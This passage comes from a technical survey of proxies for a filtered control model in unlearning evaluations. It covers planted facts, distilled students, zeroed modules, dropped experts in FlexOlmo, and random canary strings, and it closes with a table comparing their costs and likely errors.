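An evaluator can also use the repetition counts to measure a test's sensitivity. If a probe detects biographies that appeared 256 times but not those that appeared four times, a negative result is weak evidence that the model lacks a fact found in only a few documents.

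Some of the planted facts are easy to guess. The researchers chose names to suit each invented person's nationality, so a model that has never seen the biography can often infer the country from the name. Each biography also contains a long random identifier, which no model could infer. If a test flags the standard model on nationality but not on the identifier, it is detecting inference, but if it flags the model on both, the test has a more basic fault.

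A model may not store planted facts the way it stores ordinary ones. Most real facts appear in the training data in many different wordings and are connected to other facts, while a planted biography usually repeats word for word and is connected to nothing else. The model may therefore store the biography more as a piece of text than as knowledge about a person, and a test might then detect it more easily than an ordinary fact. The Hubble release includes models trained on paraphrases of the planted text, which removes the difference in wording.

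The Hubble corpus is public, so researchers could investigate this by comparing real facts that occur in about 16 documents with planted facts that appeared 16 times. They could apply the same unlearning method to both and measure how quickly each returns. If the two behave alike, error rates from planted facts probably apply to real facts too. Even then, recalling a biography is very different from having the skill to carry out a laboratory procedure.

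### Distilling an unlearned model

Another approach uses the exposed model to train a new one, while trying not to pass on the unwanted knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a randomly initialized model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Even if unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, the new model has little chance to learn it.

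They compared the students with a model trained on perfectly filtered data, which was possible because the knowledge to be removed was easy to separate from the rest. In one setting, language models with 100 million parameters were meant to keep English and lose Korean. In the other, models were meant to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division.

Their first experiment tested whether a model's outputs can show that it lacks knowledge. They took a model that knew both English and Korean and trained it to imitate the filtered model until the two gave almost identical predictions, including on Korean text. They did the same with a model that started from random weights. Then they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The model that had known Korean relearned it much faster than the filtered model learned it. The model that started from random weights learned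 it at about the filtered model's pace.

The two students differed only in their starting weights, so this is strong evidence that matching a never-exposed model's outputs does not remove knowledge. It also suggests that the student trained from random weights could serve as a control. In practice there would be no filtered model to imitate, so the student would have to learn from an unlearned one. Lee and colleagues found that such students came close to the filtered model's resistance to relearning in some cases but not all. In arithmetic, one unlearning method left its teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted operations and 62% on the ones to keep, while another left its teacher with 1.3% and 80%. The first teacher was worse on both measures, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

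Training a student from scratch takes about as much compute as retraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting it partway:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

A small α leaves most of the unlearned model in place, so the student recovers its general abilities quickly but also relearns the unwanted skill quickly. Larger values make the student more resistant to relearning but require more compute. At the strongest setting, the student was as resistant as the filtered model while using 60% to 80% of the compute, and the method required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. At that ratio, the equivalent of a $700 million frontier run would still cost $420 million to $560 million.

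The evidence is weaker for dangerous knowledge. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and compared the result with other unlearning methods, not with a Gemma trained on filtered data. The student resisted relearning better than its teacher but scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a general exam benchmark. They suspect they trained the student too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining.

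A distilled student can also make the floor too high or too low. If the teacher still shows some of the target knowledge, the student can learn it, and the floor will be too high. If the unlearning method trained the teacher to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers, the student will copy that. A model that never saw the data would still favor plausible answers, so the student would score below it and the floor would be too low. Lee and colleagues matched their students to the filtered model on relearning speed, which doesn't show that the two would get the same score on a multiple-choice test or a probe.

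### Parts that a developer can switch off

Some developers could build the control into the exposed model. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of each layer for the target subject and train the model so that the rest learns as little about it as possible. For text labelled as on-target, training updates only the reserved part. For text labelled as off-target, the developer switches off the reserved part so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. For unlabelled text, training updates everything. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to produce the control. The exposed model and the control come from the same run and share all their other weights, so chance variation between runs can't explain a difference between them.

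Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, even unlabelled text on the target subject tends to change that part most. Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge still leaks into the rest of the model by removing Spanish from models trained on English and Spanish children's stories. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After they zeroed the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. About 0.7% of the unlabelled material had therefore leaked, whereas all of it would have got through if a filter had missed the same text.

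For a more realistic test, they trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. A weak filter dropped articles classified as biology, and a strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The researchers then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did:

| Model | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
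| Unlearned after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Zeroed part | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

The zeroed model relearned at about the same speed as a filtered one, but before fine-tuning it predicted biology worse than either filtered model. That may be because it learned less from biology hidden in other articles, or because zeroing the part did some damage. It was also slightly worse at general subjects, by an amount equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the training compute. When the researchers compared it with a weak-filter model stopped early to match its general ability, the two relearned at the same pace in the later stages. If damage explains any of the zeroed model's low starting score in biology, a floor based on this control will be too low.

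Leakage fell as the models in the Spanish experiment grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about frontier models. Biology, the subject being removed, made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia tokens, a much larger share than a real hazard would. The models were also too small to evaluate on WMDP, so the comparison is based on how well they predicted text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends the idea to several subjects, with a separate module for each. It reports that, across model sizes, models with a module removed perform much like models trained on filtered data, and it describes this as getting many filtered models from a single training run. A developer with four hazards to test could therefore train one model and switch off one module at a time.

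Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, separate the parts more completely. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text, froze it, and trained a separate expert module beside it on each of seven other datasets, such as news, code and mathematics. They then combined the modules. Because no module trained on another's private dataset, dropping the news expert guarantees that no weights trained on the news dataset remain.

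To measure how much text someone could extract, Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations per document. The public model, which had not seen the mathematics data, still reproduced 0.1% of the documents nearly word for word, because some openings allow only one sensible continuation. A conventional model trained on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7%, which is 40% of the way from the public model's rate to the conventional model's.

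The public model is the nearest thing in the study to a filtered baseline, but it lacks all seven datasets, not just the mathematics. Its other scores show how little the removal of a dataset can say about a capability:

| Task | Public model | FlexOlmo with all experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |

The public model was almost unable to code or do mathematics without the datasets for those tasks, but withholding news articles hardly affected its news writing, presumably because it could learn most of that skill from other text. If a dangerous skill is more like news writing than coding, a control made by dropping an expert will still have much of the skill, and the floor it sets will be too high.

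Anyone who wants a control of this kind has to decide on the parts before training starts. The developer of an existing conventional model would have to train a new one.

### Random strings

An auditor may have only one finished model, with no way to train others, and want to know whether that model was trained on a particular document. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls this the most realistic situation for an audit and notes that it rules out the strongest attacks, which depend on training reference models. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the auditor generally can't know how often a test gives false alarms.

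Their reason is that the false-alarm rate is the share of models not trained on the document that the test would wrongly flag, and the auditor has no such models. Testing the model on other documents it never saw is not a substitute. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article would happen to predict it very well, and no model predicts any other unseen article well. A test that treats good prediction as a sign of training then has a 50% false-alarm rate for this article, but an auditor who estimates the rate from the other unseen articles will get 0%.

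The comparison documents usually differ from the target as well. Those written after the model's training describe newer events. Unpublished drafts of the target article are more similar to it, but other people may quote and discuss the published version. A model that never trained on the article may have trained on those quotations, and so may assign a higher probability to the article's wording than to that of the drafts.

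Random insertion avoids these problems. The owner of a document draws one string at random from a list of 1,000, adds it to the document before anyone trains on it, and keeps the other 999 private. Later, an auditor ranks all 1,000 strings by how well the model predicts them. If the inserted string is in the top 10, the auditor concludes that the model trained on the document.

If the model never trained on the string or anything influenced by it, its ranking of the 1,000 has nothing to do with the draw. It may strongly prefer some strings to others, but the drawn string is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 positions. Ten of them trigger an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, for a list of N strings and a cutoff at rank k,

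false-alarm rate ≤ k / N

The calculation doesn't require a model that never saw the data, because the randomness comes from drawing the string, not from training. Repeating the draw for more documents makes the evidence stronger. If an owner marks 20 documents, each with a string from its own list of 1,000, and a model trained on none of them, at least two of the strings will rank in the top 10 of their lists about 1.7% of the time, and at least three about 0.1% of the time.

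These strings, known as canaries, could help check a filtered control for residual exposure. A publisher of hazardous papers could put a different random string in each paper. If several of these strings ranked near the top in a supposedly filtered model, the filter must have missed some copies.

A low rank is much weaker evidence that the model never saw the paper. The model may have trained on it once without memorising the string, or on a paraphrase that left the string out. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) relates this to differential privacy, which limits how often any such test can succeed. If training is differentially private with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the detection rate can be at most e (about 2.7) times the false-alarm rate. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would then detect at most 2.7% of the strings in the training data. Few developers train large models under such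 a strict guarantee. To measure the actual detection rate, researchers need models known to have trained on the strings, such as Hubble's.

### The proxies compared

| Proxy | Cost | What it matches | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller filtered twin | About a hundredth of a full run at a tenth of the size | The filter and training recipe | Floor too low if larger models guess or infer better |
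| Branch from a checkpoint before exposure | The rest of the run, often nearly all of it | The tested model up to the branch | Little error if the checkpoint is clean; floor too high if it isn't |
| Filtering only the last phase | About a tenth of a run in *Deep Ignorance* | All earlier training | Floor too high, because the model has already met most of the target text |
| Planted facts | A short fine-tuning run, or nothing with Hubble's released models | Known exposure, with nearly identical training data in Hubble | Test looks too sensitive if planted facts are easier to detect |
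| Distilled student | 60% to 80% of a filtered run in Lee and colleagues' experiments | The unlearned teacher's visible abilities | Floor too high if the teacher leaks; too low if the student copies its avoidance |
| Zeroed part | 5% to 6% more compute for the original run | All the other weights | Floor too low if zeroing does damage; too high if knowledge leaked into the rest |
| Dropped expert | Almost nothing once the modular model exists | The public model and all other experts | Floor too high if other data teach the same skill |
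| Random canaries | Almost nothing, but somebody must insert them before training | The tested model itself | No error in the false-alarm limit if the draw was random; exposure can go undetected |
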